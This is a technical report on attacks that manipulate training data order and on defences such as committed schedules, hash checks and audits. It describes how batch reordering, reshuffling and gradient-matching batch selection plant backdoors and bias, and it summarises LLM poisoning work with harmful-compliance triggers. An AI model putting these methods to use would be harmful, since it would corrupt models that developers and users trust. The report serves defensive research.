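# Defences against manipulation of training data order: fixed schedules, committed randomness and pipeline audits

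## How the order of training data can be used against a model

A neural network learns from its training data in small portions, and the order in which it receives the examples affects the resulting model. In an ordering attack, someone influences the model by changing only this order, without altering the examples themselves. In experiments on small models, researchers have used such attacks to lower accuracy, shift errors onto one group of people and plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular pattern in the input.

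Defences against ordering attacks either stop anyone from choosing the order or let someone check afterwards which order the training run used. A developer can publish the order before training starts, draw it from randomness that nobody can influence, let an outsider repeat parts of the run, or inspect the software and storage that deliver the data. Researchers have tested few of these measures against an ordering attack, so how well they protect a model depends heavily on how strong the attacks are and what they require.

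### Batches, shuffles and seeds

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A loss function measures how wrong the output is on a given example, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradient over a batch, the group of examples used for one update, because computing it over the whole training set before every update would take far too much computation. It then moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the length of the step. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

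Stochastic gradient descent relies on picking batches at random, so that the gradient of a batch equals, on average, the gradient of the full training set, although the gradient of any one batch can be far from it. In practice, the software usually shuffles the training set at the start of each epoch and then works through it in order. This produces a data schedule, the complete ordered list of batches and the examples in each. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that hardly anyone tests or enforces the randomness of this step.

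Computers shuffle training data with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed, software and dataset yield the same data schedule, which makes a run repeatable. But anyone who can choose the seed or tamper with the generator can also change the schedule and so influence training.

Several defences depend on a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. To make a commitment, a developer publishes the hash of a data schedule and reveals the schedule later, when anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. If the hidden content is short enough to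 guess, as a small seed is, the developer adds a long random string before hashing so that outsiders cannot find the content by trying every candidate. A commitment shows that the developer has not changed the content since publishing the hash, but not that they chose it fairly.

This report uses an invented example, the reference run, to calculate the resources that defences need. The run makes one pass, or epoch, over 1 billion sequences of 4,096 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), about 4.1 trillion tokens in total. The trainer, the party that runs the training, divides the sequences into 250,000 batches of 4,000. After every 1,000 batches, the trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights, dividing the run into 250 segments of 4 million sequences. The verifier is whoever checks the trainer's work. The single epoch matters because most of the published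 experiments ran for 5 to 300 epochs.

### Why the order changes the result

Two batches are enough to show the effect. Call their losses L₁ and L₂, the starting weights θ₁ and the learning rate η. The first update gives

θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇L₁(θ₁)

The second update uses the gradient of L₂, but at the new position θ₂, and for a small step that gradient is roughly

∇L₂(θ₂) ≈ ∇L₂(θ₁) − η∇∇L₂(θ₁)∇L₁(θ₁)

where ∇∇L₂ is the second derivative, or curvature, of the loss. Putting the two updates together, with every derivative taken at θ₁:

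θ₃ ≈ θ₁ − η(∇L₁ + ∇L₂) + η²∇∇L₂∇L₁

The sum in the middle is the same whichever batch comes first. The last term is not: after a swap it becomes η²∇∇L₁∇L₂. For N batches, Shumailov and colleagues write the general form as

θ after N steps = θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ<ⱼ ∇∇Lⱼ∇Lₖ + O(N³η³)

with one second-order contribution for every pair of batches, the curvature coming from the later batch and the gradient from the earlier one.

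A model with one weight, θ, and two training examples shows the effect of order. The examples have losses ½θ², which is smallest at 0, and ½(θ−1)², which is smallest at 1. Their gradients are θ and θ−1. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate η of 0.1. If ½θ² comes first, its gradient is zero and the weight stays at 0; the second loss then has gradient −1 and moves the weight to 0.10. In the other order, the weight first moves to 0.10, where ½θ² has gradient 0.10 and pulls it back by 0.01 to 0.09. The gap of 0.01 is η² times the curvature of 1, as given by the formula, and each order leaves the weight closer to the minimum of the last loss than the other order does.

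A learning rate of 0.01 would shrink the gap a hundredfold, to 0.0001, while total movement shrinks only tenfold. Smaller steps therefore weaken the effect, which is tiny for two batches anyway. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of batches, and the reference run has about 31 billion pairs. In a random order, most of their contributions have no common direction that anyone chose, whereas an attacker tries to line them up. The formula is not reliable for much more than this, because its error term grows as N³η³ and it stops being a good approximation over a long epoch.

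Shumailov and colleagues also derive a condition under which sorting is guaranteed to increase the order-dependent term. They consider a single weight, with curvature between positive bounds m and M and batch gradients that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Feeding the largest gradients first then increases the term, in expectation, whenever σ/μ is at least √π(M/m − 1). Real networks have many weights and negative curvature in places, so the guarantee does not extend to them. The condition does suggest why the make-up of a batch might matter more than its position. Averaging over a batch of B independent examples leaves μ unchanged and divides σ by √B. The reference run uses 4,000 sequences per batch, so its batches would differ from one another about 63 times less than single sequences do, leaving an attacker much less variation to exploit by sorting.

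The same paper includes a demonstration that uses no neural network, only a two-parameter straight line fitted to noisy points around y = 2x + 17. When the points were sorted by error and used one per update, the parameters kept oscillating around the right answer and never settled. They converged when each batch had four points and only the batches were sorted.

### Reordering, reshuffling and replacing

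Shumailov and colleagues describe an attacker who operates between the stored data and the model. The attack code could be in the operating system's handling of file requests, the disk itself, the software that samples the data, the manager of a distributed storage system, or the part of the pipeline that prefetches data. In a large project, different organisations may run these components. One could fairly ask whether someone in such a position could change the order but not the data, and any audit of the pipeline should examine this. The stronger, whitebox version of the attacker can compute the loss of the model under attack. The blackbox version has no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the dataset.

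A blackbox attacker has no access to the model, so they train a surrogate, a separate and usually much smaller model, on the same batches. During the first epoch, the attacker passes every batch along unchanged, stores its contents and trains the surrogate. At the start of each later epoch, the attacker computes the surrogate's loss on all the stored data and sorts the data by loss. Whenever the training software requests a batch, the attacker discards the one from the data loader and supplies the next one from the sorted data. Sorting by gradient would follow the theory more closely, but losses take less computation, and examples with large errors tend to have large gradients.

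An attacker can sort training data by loss in four ways: from low to high, from high to low, or by one of two policies that alternate between the ends of the sorted list. The attacker can apply these policies to three things.

- Batch reordering keeps every batch intact and changes the sequence of batches.
- Batch reshuffling moves individual examples between batches, and each example still appears once per epoch. (The order of examples inside a batch is irrelevant, since the update averages over them.)
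- Batch replacement lets examples or whole batches repeat or drop out.

The published attack would be difficult to carry out on the reference run because it uses the first epoch to observe the data, and the reference run has only one epoch. An attacker would need either to read the data in advance or to sort only as much of it as fits in a buffer. Reading ahead is plausible from inside the storage system, but much less so from a component that handles one batch at a time.

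### What the attacks cost in accuracy

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs labelled with ten and a hundred classes, and AGNews, a set of news texts sorted by topic. The victims were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which are standard image classifiers, and a small text classifier that averages word embeddings. The surrogates were weaker models, and the one for CIFAR-10 was LeNet-5, a design from 1998. Training lasted 100, 200 and 50 epochs on the three datasets respectively. On CIFAR-10 the optimiser was Adam, a common refinement of SGD, with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times its usual default. This high rate favours the attacker. Shumailov and colleagues searched widely over settings and concluded that the attacks need a sufficiently high learning rate.

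With batches of 32, the CIFAR-10 model reached 90.5% accuracy on test images when it was not attacked. Reordering whole batches lowered this to between 78% and 80%, and reshuffling examples lowered it to between 26% and 31%. The reshuffling figures understate the damage because they come from each run's best checkpoint, which was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only watching. For nearly all of the training that followed, these models did about as well as guessing. Whitebox and blackbox attackers did similar damage, so a crude surrogate model appears to be good enough for the attack.

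The table in the appendix includes a second setting that the headline results leave out, and the results for one of the attacks differ there. The ranges below cover all four policies and batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128. They give the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an unattacked model with the same batch size.

| Attack | Later epochs use | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
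|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch reordering | stored batches from epoch one | 10 to 15 lost | 18 to 25 lost | 1.1 lost to 1.6 gained |
| Batch reordering | freshly sampled data | 1.6 lost to 0.3 gained | 3.2 lost to 0.6 gained | 0.7 lost to 1.3 gained |
| Batch reshuffling | stored data from epoch one | 59 to 78 lost | 44 to 65 lost | 1 to 39 lost |
| Batch reshuffling | freshly sampled data | 55 to 80 lost | 13 to 62 lost | 2 to 54 lost |

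Reordering lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10 to 15 points when the attacker reused the batches from epoch one, and by under 2 points when the attacker resampled the data every epoch before sorting. According to the appendix, resampling changes which images are batched together in each epoch and also recomputes the random crops and rotations applied to each image. When the batches are reused, the model sees the same version of every image, grouped with the same other images, for a hundred epochs. Random crops are meant to prevent memorisation, and the training figures suggest that the model memorised its images when the crops stayed fixed. With stored, reordered batches, it scored above 99% on its own training images, compared with 95.5% for the unattacked model, while its test accuracy fell.

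The experiments lack a control run that reuses the stored batches in random order, so we can't tell how much of the 10 to 15 points comes from the order and how much from the frozen crops and frozen batches. The resampled row suggests that the order contributes little. The AGNews results are consistent with this. Shumailov and colleagues mention random crops and rotations only for the CIFAR images, and reordering the news texts did essentially no harm in either setting. These are single runs, and accuracy on the language task can vary by up to 15 points between runs, but all 24 results were within 2 points of the baseline. A defence that repeats one fixed order in every epoch may also reduce accuracy if it reuses the same batches and crops.

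Reshuffling still did severe damage on CIFAR-10 in both settings. It should be the stronger attack because sorting individual examples by loss groups them by difficulty, so no batch resembles the dataset and each update pulls the weights towards a different unrepresentative sample. The harm varied more on other datasets. On CIFAR-100 with fresh data, reshuffling lowered accuracy by 13 to 19 points with batches of 32, and by 57 to 62 points with batches of 128. On AGNews, three of the four policies did heavy damage, while the fourth, which alternates inwards from the two ends of the sorted list, mostly lowered accuracy by a point or two.

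Batch normalisation may account for some of the harm to the image models. ResNets normalise their internal signals using statistics of the current batch, so a batch of similar images distorts those signals as well as the gradient. Shumailov and colleagues do not measure this effect separately. It cannot explain all the harm from reordering, because the small text classifier, as they describe it, has no such layers and still lost up to 54 points. But transformer language models normalise each token on its own, so the CIFAR results may overstate the danger to them.

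An attack doesn't have to last the whole run to do damage. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack took place only during epoch ten, with random order before and after. The worst variant, in which every batch held a single class, set training back by more than 90 epochs. Reordering the batches from low to high loss left the model 3 points down at epoch 100. This is the paper's closest thing to clean evidence that the sequence of batches alone does lasting harm, but results on the image tasks varied by 1 to 3 points between runs, so the drop is at the edge of the noise.

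If this reading is right, a defence gets most of its value from fixing which examples share a batch. A verifier who could confirm the contents of every batch, but not the order of the batches, would still block the attack that produced the dramatic results.

### Backdoors without a single false example

An ordinary backdoor attack adds doctored examples to the training set, such as pictures with a coloured patch and a false label. The model learns to associate the patch, called the trigger, with the attacker's label. The ordering version works because an update depends only on the batch's averaged gradient, and two quite different batches can have nearly the same one. Shumailov and colleagues first compute the gradient that a doctored batch would produce. They then draw 300 random batches of genuine, correctly labelled pictures and train the model on the one whose gradient is closest to that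 target, so the doctored pictures never enter the training run.

The test used VGG-16, another image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, with triggers that altered 30% of the picture. Trigger accuracy is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class; chance is about 10%. With a flag-like pattern across the whole picture, an attacker with access to the model reached 91% ± 13, and one with only a surrogate model reached 68% ± 19. The ± figures show the spread across target classes. Training on openly doctored data gave over 99%. Accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed, so an ordinary test of the finished model would not reveal the attack. Most models learned the trigger after three to five of the chosen batches.

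The two headline figures come from different batch sizes. With 32 pictures per batch, the attack reached 91% with access to the model and 56% without; with 128, it reached 69% and 68%. The other trigger, nine white lines, was much weaker, at 22% to 34% with access and 16% to 18% without. On AGNews, a trigger of fifty commas reached 69% with batches of 32, 36% with batches of 64 and 5% with batches of 128. This decline suggests that the attack would be harder on a large language training run, since averaging over more text leaves less freedom to imitate a particular gradient, but any figure for batches of 4,000 sequences would be a guess.

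A narrower attack targets a single input instead of a trigger. After ten clean epochs, the attacker fed the model chosen batches until it misclassified one randomly selected picture. This took three to five batches for ResNet-18 and VGG-11, about ten for MobileNet and about fifty for VGG-16. No model lost more than 10% of its accuracy.

Shumailov and colleagues argue that the method can imitate any update if the covariance matrix of the gradients is non-singular, which roughly means that the gradients of the genuine examples together span every direction in which the weights can change. This condition fails for modern networks. VGG-16, for example, has millions of weights, and the gradients from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures cannot span millions of directions. The experiments show that a rough match is often good enough, but they do not establish the broader claim that an attacker could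 introduce arbitrary behaviour.

All of these backdoors needed batch replacement. The attacker drew batches freely, so some examples appeared more often than others, and a verifier could notice this by counting appearances. Relying on counts would be unwise, though, because the matching step doesn't require repeats. In a run with a billion sequences, an attacker could assemble a few dozen special batches from unused examples and serve the rest normally, and every count would be correct. Neither this paper nor the later ones discussed below test whether such a backdoor would work.

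Attackers can also exploit random choices other than order. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applies the same matching idea to the settings of AugMix, a routine that randomly distorts training pictures, instead of to the choice of batches. Because those settings are continuous, the attacker can search for a good match by gradient descent, whereas the ordering attack has to try random batches. The backdoor reached 95.77% trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reduced normal accuracy by 4.7 points. It worked best with the largest batches, the opposite of the result for the ordering attack with model access, though the two results are not strictly comparable because the victim networks differed. Proof that every example arrived on schedule does not show whether the distortions applied to it were manipulated.

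### The last batches of an epoch

The toy example above ended nearer to whichever loss came last. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) found something similar in real classifiers while studying why measures of fairness between groups vary so much from one training run to the next. Their paper, *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, turned the finding into what is probably the cleanest ordering attack in the literature.

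Most of their models were small, with one hidden layer of 64 units. The main task was to predict from tabular data whether a person earns at least $50,000. They measured unfairness by average odds, the mean of the gaps between men and women in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. They trained 50 models with different starting weights and the same shuffling, and 50 with the same starting weights and different shuffling. In the first group the fairness scores rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. In the second group the correlation was 0.04, so a model's fairness at any point in training depended almost entirely on the order of its data.

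The variation in scores came from the most recent data. Ganesh and colleagues continued training 1,000 checkpoints with varied histories on the same sequence of batches. The scores gradually converged, and within one epoch of 1,070 batches they were much the same regardless of earlier training.

An attacker can choose a ratio of high to low earners among the women, build batches in that ratio until the supply runs out, and place them at the end of the epoch, with the leftover data at the beginning. One epoch in this order was enough to raise a trained model's accuracy for one group and lower it for the other, and overall accuracy barely changed except at extreme ratios. An adversarial ratio of one high earner to three low earners increased the bias even when training included measures to reduce it. A loss function that penalises unequal error rates limited the damage but did not prevent it.

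The attacker needs only each person's label and group membership, with no surrogate model or access to the real one. Every example appears exactly once. Neither monitoring overall accuracy nor counting how often each example appears would reveal much. The attack was tested only on tiny networks that had already converged, using tabular data and, in one experiment, features extracted from photographs of faces.

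### A modest result from 2026

The most recent ordering attack is far weaker. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) targets a known defect of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for any negative input. A unit whose input is negative for every example passes no gradient back and may never recover. The attacker has full access to the model and tries to push units into that state by choosing the first few training examples. To fill each position, the attacker retrains on the sequence chosen so far plus each remaining candidate from a pool of 5,000 in turn, and keeps the candidate that leaves the smallest sum of weights in the target layer.

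On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, ordering the first 100 examples in this way lowered test accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. Each condition had only one run, and ordering 50 examples did less harm than ordering 20, which is consistent with chance accounting for much of these differences. Every attacked model finished with higher accuracy than it had after its first epoch. As written, the search procedure needs about 25 million example updates to choose 100 examples, some 80 times the computation of the five epochs it disrupts. Li and colleagues describe the effect as modest, and propose auditing the sample order as a defence but do not test it. Their other attacks, which add 200 synthetic digits to a training set that the victim then shuffles, lowered accuracy by around 10 points in most cases, so they are the better option for an attacker who can add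 data.

### Large language models

None of these papers tests an order-only attack on a large language model. The closest evidence comes from experiments that alter some of the training data and vary where the altered examples appear. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents can backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. Their appendices report experiments that vary the position of the poisoned data in training.

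In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, for a single epoch so that a trigger phrase would make it comply with harmful requests. Spreading the poisoned samples evenly through the data worked best, though putting them all at the end worked about as well when there were 100 or more. Putting them all at the start mostly failed because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. With only 20 poisoned samples, however, the attack worked when they came at the start but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this exception and treat it as a sign that the path of training matters in ways that nobody yet understands.

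The advantage of placing poison last also depended on the learning rate, which was constant in all the results above. When the rate fell steadily towards zero over the epoch, as it does in many large runs, poison at the end became ineffective because the final steps were too small to teach the model anything. Ganesh and colleagues also used a constant rate, so their finding about the last batches may not carry over to the last segments of the reference run. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore not assume that an attacker would target the end.

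Position mattered much less in pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B, an open model with a fully documented training run. They took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through the run, halfway, and almost the end, and trained each on up to ten batches made up entirely of poisoned data, at the same low learning rate. Four batches were enough to create a strong backdoor at all three points, and further training on clean data eroded it only slowly.

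How densely the poisoned samples were packed mattered more. For the same number of poisoned samples, packing them into a few batches was less effective than scattering them over many. The suggested reason is that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that each contain some poison, and dense packing puts the samples into too few updates. In the reference run, 250 poisoned sequences would all fit into one batch of 4,000, where they would contribute to a single update. A fair shuffle would scatter them, on average one per segment. The largest of these experiments used about 260 billion tokens, a sixteenth of the reference run, so the figure of 250 is an extrapolation. But to the extent that it holds, a fair shuffle gives a data poisoner close to the best arrangement available, so proving that the shuffle was fair does not protect against this attack.

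## Fixing the data order before training starts

The most direct defence against an ordering attack is to write the order down before training and compare every batch with the list when it arrives. If an attacker then changed the order by tampering with the disk, the sampling code or the prefetching code, the altered batches would fail the comparison. Nobody appears to have tested such a check against a real ordering attack, but what it can detect follows from the properties of hash functions. Its two main weaknesses are that a trainer can write a harmful list and that some kinds of training use data created during the run.

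### Writing the schedule down

The trainer first freezes the dataset. For a language model, this means turning the documents into finished training sequences and numbering them, from 0 to 999,999,999 in the reference run. The trainer then hashes each sequence with SHA-256, which gives a 32-byte hash, or digest. The data schedule is a separate list of the sequence numbers in training order. The first 4,000 numbers make up batch one, the next 4,000 batch two, and so on.

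The trainer needs both the list and the digests. The data loader, the software that fetches examples and assembles batches, uses the list to choose which sequences to request. But an attacker inside the storage system could answer a request for sequence 17 with the contents of sequence 42, and the loader would still appear to be following the list. The trainer can detect the swap by hashing the delivered text and comparing the result with the digest for sequence 17.

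The trainer could commit to the schedule with a Merkle tree, which lets a verifier check one sequence without the whole file. A single hash of the file would also commit the trainer, but the verifier would then need the whole file to check anything. To build the tree, the trainer puts the digests in training order, hashes them in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the trainer to every sequence and its position. To prove that a sequence belongs at a given position, the trainer supplies the sequence and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the hashes up to the root. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests hashing a dataset this way so that the trainer has to reveal only the part the verifier needs. Anyone who holds the full set of digests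 can test whether a particular sequence is in the dataset, so a trainer with private data would publish only the root.

For the reference run, the files are small:

| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule, as 32-bit numbers | 1 billion × 4 bytes | 4 GB |
| Digests of all sequences | 1 billion × 32 bytes | 32 GB |
| Digests of all batches | 250,000 × 32 bytes | 8 MB |
| Merkle path for one sequence | 30 × 32 bytes | 960 bytes |
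| Published root | 1 × 32 bytes | 32 bytes |

The path has 30 hashes because 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

Hashing also takes little compute. At four bytes per token, the dataset takes up about 16.4 TB, and a processor core that hashes 1 GB per second could process it in four and a half hours. If training took 30 days, the loader would deliver only about 6 MB of tokens per second, so hashing every sequence again on arrival would hardly slow it down. In a large run, each machine receives only part of a batch, but the machines can send their digests, totalling 128 KB per batch, to one place for comparison.

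The check on the data order has to run after the last component that an attacker could control. If it runs inside the loader, an attacker who controls a later component can still change the batch. The verifier also has to be able to trust the log that records the result.

### Counting examples instead

A simpler check doesn't need the schedule. If every example should appear exactly once per epoch, a verifier can keep one bit per example, 125 MB for the reference run, and set it when that example arrives. To see how much this misses, suppose six examples are scheduled in three batches, {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, and compare three checks: counting examples, comparing the contents of the batches but not their order, and comparing each batch with the one scheduled for that position.

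| Delivered batches | Attack | Count | Batch contents | Contents and position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {5,6}, {1,2}, {3,4} | Reordering | passes | passes | fails |
| {1,3}, {2,5}, {4,6} | Reshuffling | passes | fails | fails |
| {1,2}, {1,2}, {5,6} | Replacement | fails | fails | fails |

The count detects replacement because some examples repeat and others go missing. It does not detect reordering or reshuffling, and reshuffling was the attack that severely damaged image classifiers. It would also miss a backdoor built from batches of unused examples. A repeated example shows up immediately, but a missing one shows up only at the end of the epoch, which in the reference run is the end of training.

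Comparing the contents of batches catches much more. The trainer sorts the digests within each batch before hashing them together, since the order inside a batch does not affect the update. Once the trainer has a schedule, adding each batch's position takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to compare only the contents.

A training run that nobody has manipulated can also fail a check that every example appears exactly once. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained their models on about 300 billion tokens. One version of their dataset contained 334 billion tokens, so about a tenth of it may never have reached the model. The other contained 207 billion, so training went through it about one and a half times. Some trainers also repeat their best sources on purpose. The verifier therefore needs the schedule to know how often each example should appear.

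### What determines the batches

A schedule or a seed determines the batches only if everything between the raw documents and the model stays the same. A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and a new version may split the same text differently. Packing software then joins documents end to end and cuts the stream into sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a sequence can hold the end of one document and the beginning of another. Removing one token near the start moves every later cut and changes every later digest. The sequences also depend on the order in which the software reads the shards (the files that hold the dataset) and on the mixture weights, which set how much text comes from each source.

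Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that when some Pythia models were trained on a second, partial pass through their data, the pass used the same documents but, because of packing, not necessarily the same sequences. A trainer who hashes finished sequences has already made all the packing choices, whereas an outsider who starts from the raw documents has to reproduce them.

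Other settings affect which sequences share a batch. The batch size determines where each batch ends, so if the trainer changes it during the run, the schedule has to record when. Loaders often use several worker processes. If eight workers read separate shards and take turns supplying examples, switching to sixteen workers changes the batches. If the loader takes whichever example is ready first, the order depends on disk speed and nobody can list it in advance.

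Crashes need particular care. If the reference run stops at batch 130,400 and the last checkpoint came after batch 130,000, the loader has to go back to batch 130,001. If it carries on from batch 130,401, the restored model never learns from 1.6 million sequences, and if it starts a new shuffle, it will repeat some examples and miss others. Even a correct restart delivers 400 batches twice, so the verifier must discount the first delivery.

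The data order also depends, less obviously, on the state of the pseudorandom generator. Code that measures the model during training may draw from the same generator as the shuffle, and every extra draw changes the numbers that later shuffles receive. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) describes a training framework that copies the model, the optimiser and the generator's state before each measurement and restores them afterwards. The framework reproduces a run bit for bit on identical hardware and software, but the results on other hardware are only similar. A schedule is easier to reproduce than the weights because small rounding differences between machines do not affect a fixed list.

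Loaders that look up batches by step number avoid many of these problems. Such a loader finds the 4,000 sequence numbers for a step directly, however many workers fetch the text, and needs only the right step number to restart. A loader that streams through its shards has to save its place in each shard, along with the contents of any shuffle buffer.

### Orders that developers have published

Pythia, a suite of language models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, is a well-documented example of training with a known data order. Biderman and colleagues trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model was trained on the same data in the same order. The team released 154 checkpoints per model, most of them 1,000 batches apart, along with the tokenised files and a script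 that rebuilds the data loader. Anyone can therefore read the batch used at each training step and match each checkpoint to the exact data that came before it.

They published the order to help researchers study training, and they don't describe any commitment to it before the run. Outsiders have to trust that the published order is the one used in training, and for one model it probably wasn't. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used the fact that language models tend to give slightly higher probability to text they were trained on recently. The probabilities from the 2.8-billion-parameter model labelled as deduplicated showed no correlation with the order of the deduplicated data. They did correlate with the order of the original data, and the chance of a correlation that strong arising at random was about 10⁻⁶⁰.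 The model was probably mislabelled. Lesci and colleagues had already left this model out of their study because its checkpoints and data order might not match.

Kuditipudi and colleagues could not get the order of the second epoch for OLMo-1.7, one version of the Allen Institute for AI's family of open language models. They had to test the model against the first epoch, of which it retained less, and used five million sequences where one million had been enough for other versions. They also thank two people, who both co-wrote the OLMo 2 paper, for help in reconstructing the OLMo training data.

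Even when developers want outsiders to know the order, the files can go missing or be mislabelled. Publishing a root before training would not have prevented the Pythia mistake, but a batch-by-batch comparison during the run would have exposed it within the first batch.

### An order is only as innocent as its author

A trainer who writes the schedule can put an attack into it, publish the root and then follow the schedule exactly. The fairness attack by Ganesh and colleagues would work well this way, because the trainer can arrange the last batches of the epoch without knowing the model's weights.

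Backdoors that imitate a chosen gradient are harder to prepare in advance, because a batch's gradient depends on the model's weights when the batch arrives. An attacker who sets the data order and also controls the starting weights and the software could estimate those weights by rehearsing the run in private, but this would take as much computation as the real run up to the point of attack. A surrogate model might need less computation, but the surrogates in the published attacks were trained alongside the victim model, and nobody has tested whether one trained beforehand would work.

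Choosing the starting weights at random after the trainer has committed to the schedule would make the rehearsal much less useful. Choi and colleagues rely on a similar principle. If trainers must fix their data before they know which weights it will update, they can't design examples to push the model in a chosen direction at a chosen time. A complete remedy must also prevent trainers from choosing the order, by deriving it from a seed that nobody could choose.

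### Repeating one order

Even a randomly drawn order may not be neutral if the trainer repeats it in every epoch. LeDoux trained four small transformers to add two numbers modulo 9,973, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 9,973. The training set contained 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs. The models had the same starting weights, examples and settings, and only the order of the data differed.

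One of four models received the training examples in a new random order each epoch. It memorised them but got only 0.30% of unseen pairs right after 5,000 epochs. The second received the examples in a single random order, repeated every epoch, and got 99.5% right after 659 epochs. The third received them sorted by the remainder when the first number is divided by 99, also repeated every epoch, and reached 99.5% after 487 epochs. The fourth received them sorted by their answers and never did better than chance.

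LeDoux's explanation relies on the second-order term that makes the result of training on two batches depend on their order. The term's effects add up when the order repeats each epoch, but mostly cancel with a fresh shuffle because the term then points in a new direction each time. The trained networks provide some evidence for this. Networks can solve modular addition by representing numbers as waves of particular frequencies, and in all six runs with the sorted order, the strongest frequency was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to the nearest whole number. Each run had different starting weights and a different random sample of pairs, which suggests that the frequency came from the order.

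The result may depend heavily on the task. Almost any fixed order of numbers on a cycle contains some periodic pattern, which is what a network needs for modular addition, and LeDoux accepts that this may not be true of other tasks. The effect also shrinks when data is plentiful. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, every model learned the task, in 230 epochs with a repeated random order and 253 with fresh shuffles. With much weaker weight decay (which keeps weights small), the gap was larger, at 1,206 epochs against 1,776. In the main experiment, all six runs with a repeated random order succeeded within 700 epochs, as did five of six with the sorted order, but LeDoux tried fresh shuffles with only one seed.

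Repeating the order also repeats the batches, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The experiments by Shumailov and colleagues had the same problem, and there reusing stored batches of images came with lower test accuracy. It's hard to predict whether repetition will help or hurt, which is a reason to avoid it when the aim is a neutral order. A trainer can instead commit to a different order for each epoch, which takes another 4 GB per epoch. The reference run has only one epoch, so nothing repeats. LeDoux did not test whether a pattern within a single pass could have a similar effect.

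The experiment also suggests that a harmful order would be hard to notice from the gradients. LeDoux estimated how much of each epoch's total gradient depended on the order, and got between 83% and 89% for all four models, including the one with fresh shuffles, so this measure cannot be used to distinguish a deliberate order from a random one.

### Orders that improve training

Some developers order their training data to improve their models. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, reuse the quality scores that developers often compute when filtering text. Their two methods, STR and SAW, broadly go from low-scoring to high-scoring text, but around certain points they pass through a range of scores several times so that the model does not forget earlier material. SAW reverses every second pass to avoid sudden jumps in score. An optional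 last step shuffles the text within small windows so that the sequences in a batch do not all have nearly the same score.

Dai and colleagues compared these methods with random order on models of 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using two datasets of 50 billion tokens. The new orders raised average accuracy on the test questions by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest model went from 47.7% to 50.1% with SAW on one of the datasets. Both methods beat random order at every size, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the results for individual models have no error bars. They had also picked the settings by comparing several on a smaller run.

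Their smaller experiments are consistent with some of the evidence from attacks. Ending training with high-scoring text helped, but low-scoring text at the end mostly did not. Shuffling within windows usually improved an otherwise sorted order, which fits the finding that batches of very similar examples can do harm.

A rule that allowed only random orders would give up these gains. A trainer could instead commit to the scores and the sorting code, and the verifier could rebuild the schedule from them. The scores would take up another 4 GB at four bytes each. The verifier would also have to judge whether the scores had been manipulated, since anyone who can change them can reorder the examples. If the trainer also committed to the scoring model, the verifier could recompute a sample of the scores. Shuffling within windows and breaking ties between equal scores would still require a random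 seed.

This works less neatly for methods that depend on the model being trained. *D³* (2026) describes a method that estimates how training on one portion of the data affects another through the curvature of the loss, then solves an optimisation problem to find an order. GraB, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses gradients from earlier epochs to arrange the next one. LeDoux reports that models learned faster with it than with random shuffling on image and language tasks. But the order of an epoch does not exist until the previous epoch has finished. The trainer can commit to the program that will produce the order, but checking the output means repeating some of the gradient calculations. GraB also cannot be used in the reference run, which has no earlier epochs to supply gradients.

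### Data that nobody can list in advance

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to prompts, a program or another model scores them, and a weight update makes high-scoring answers more likely. These answers are the training data, and they depend on the model's current weights. Choi and colleagues state that their method therefore does not apply to reinforcement learning or other online training.

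A trainer can commit to the prompts, their order, the scoring program and the seeds that the model uses to generate answers. This prevents an attacker from rearranging the prompts, but does not cover the answers themselves. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Blagoev and colleagues (2025), who showed that an attacker could poison training through the answers in a decentralised system, where many untrusted computers generate them. To check the answers, a verifier would have to generate them again from the right checkpoint.

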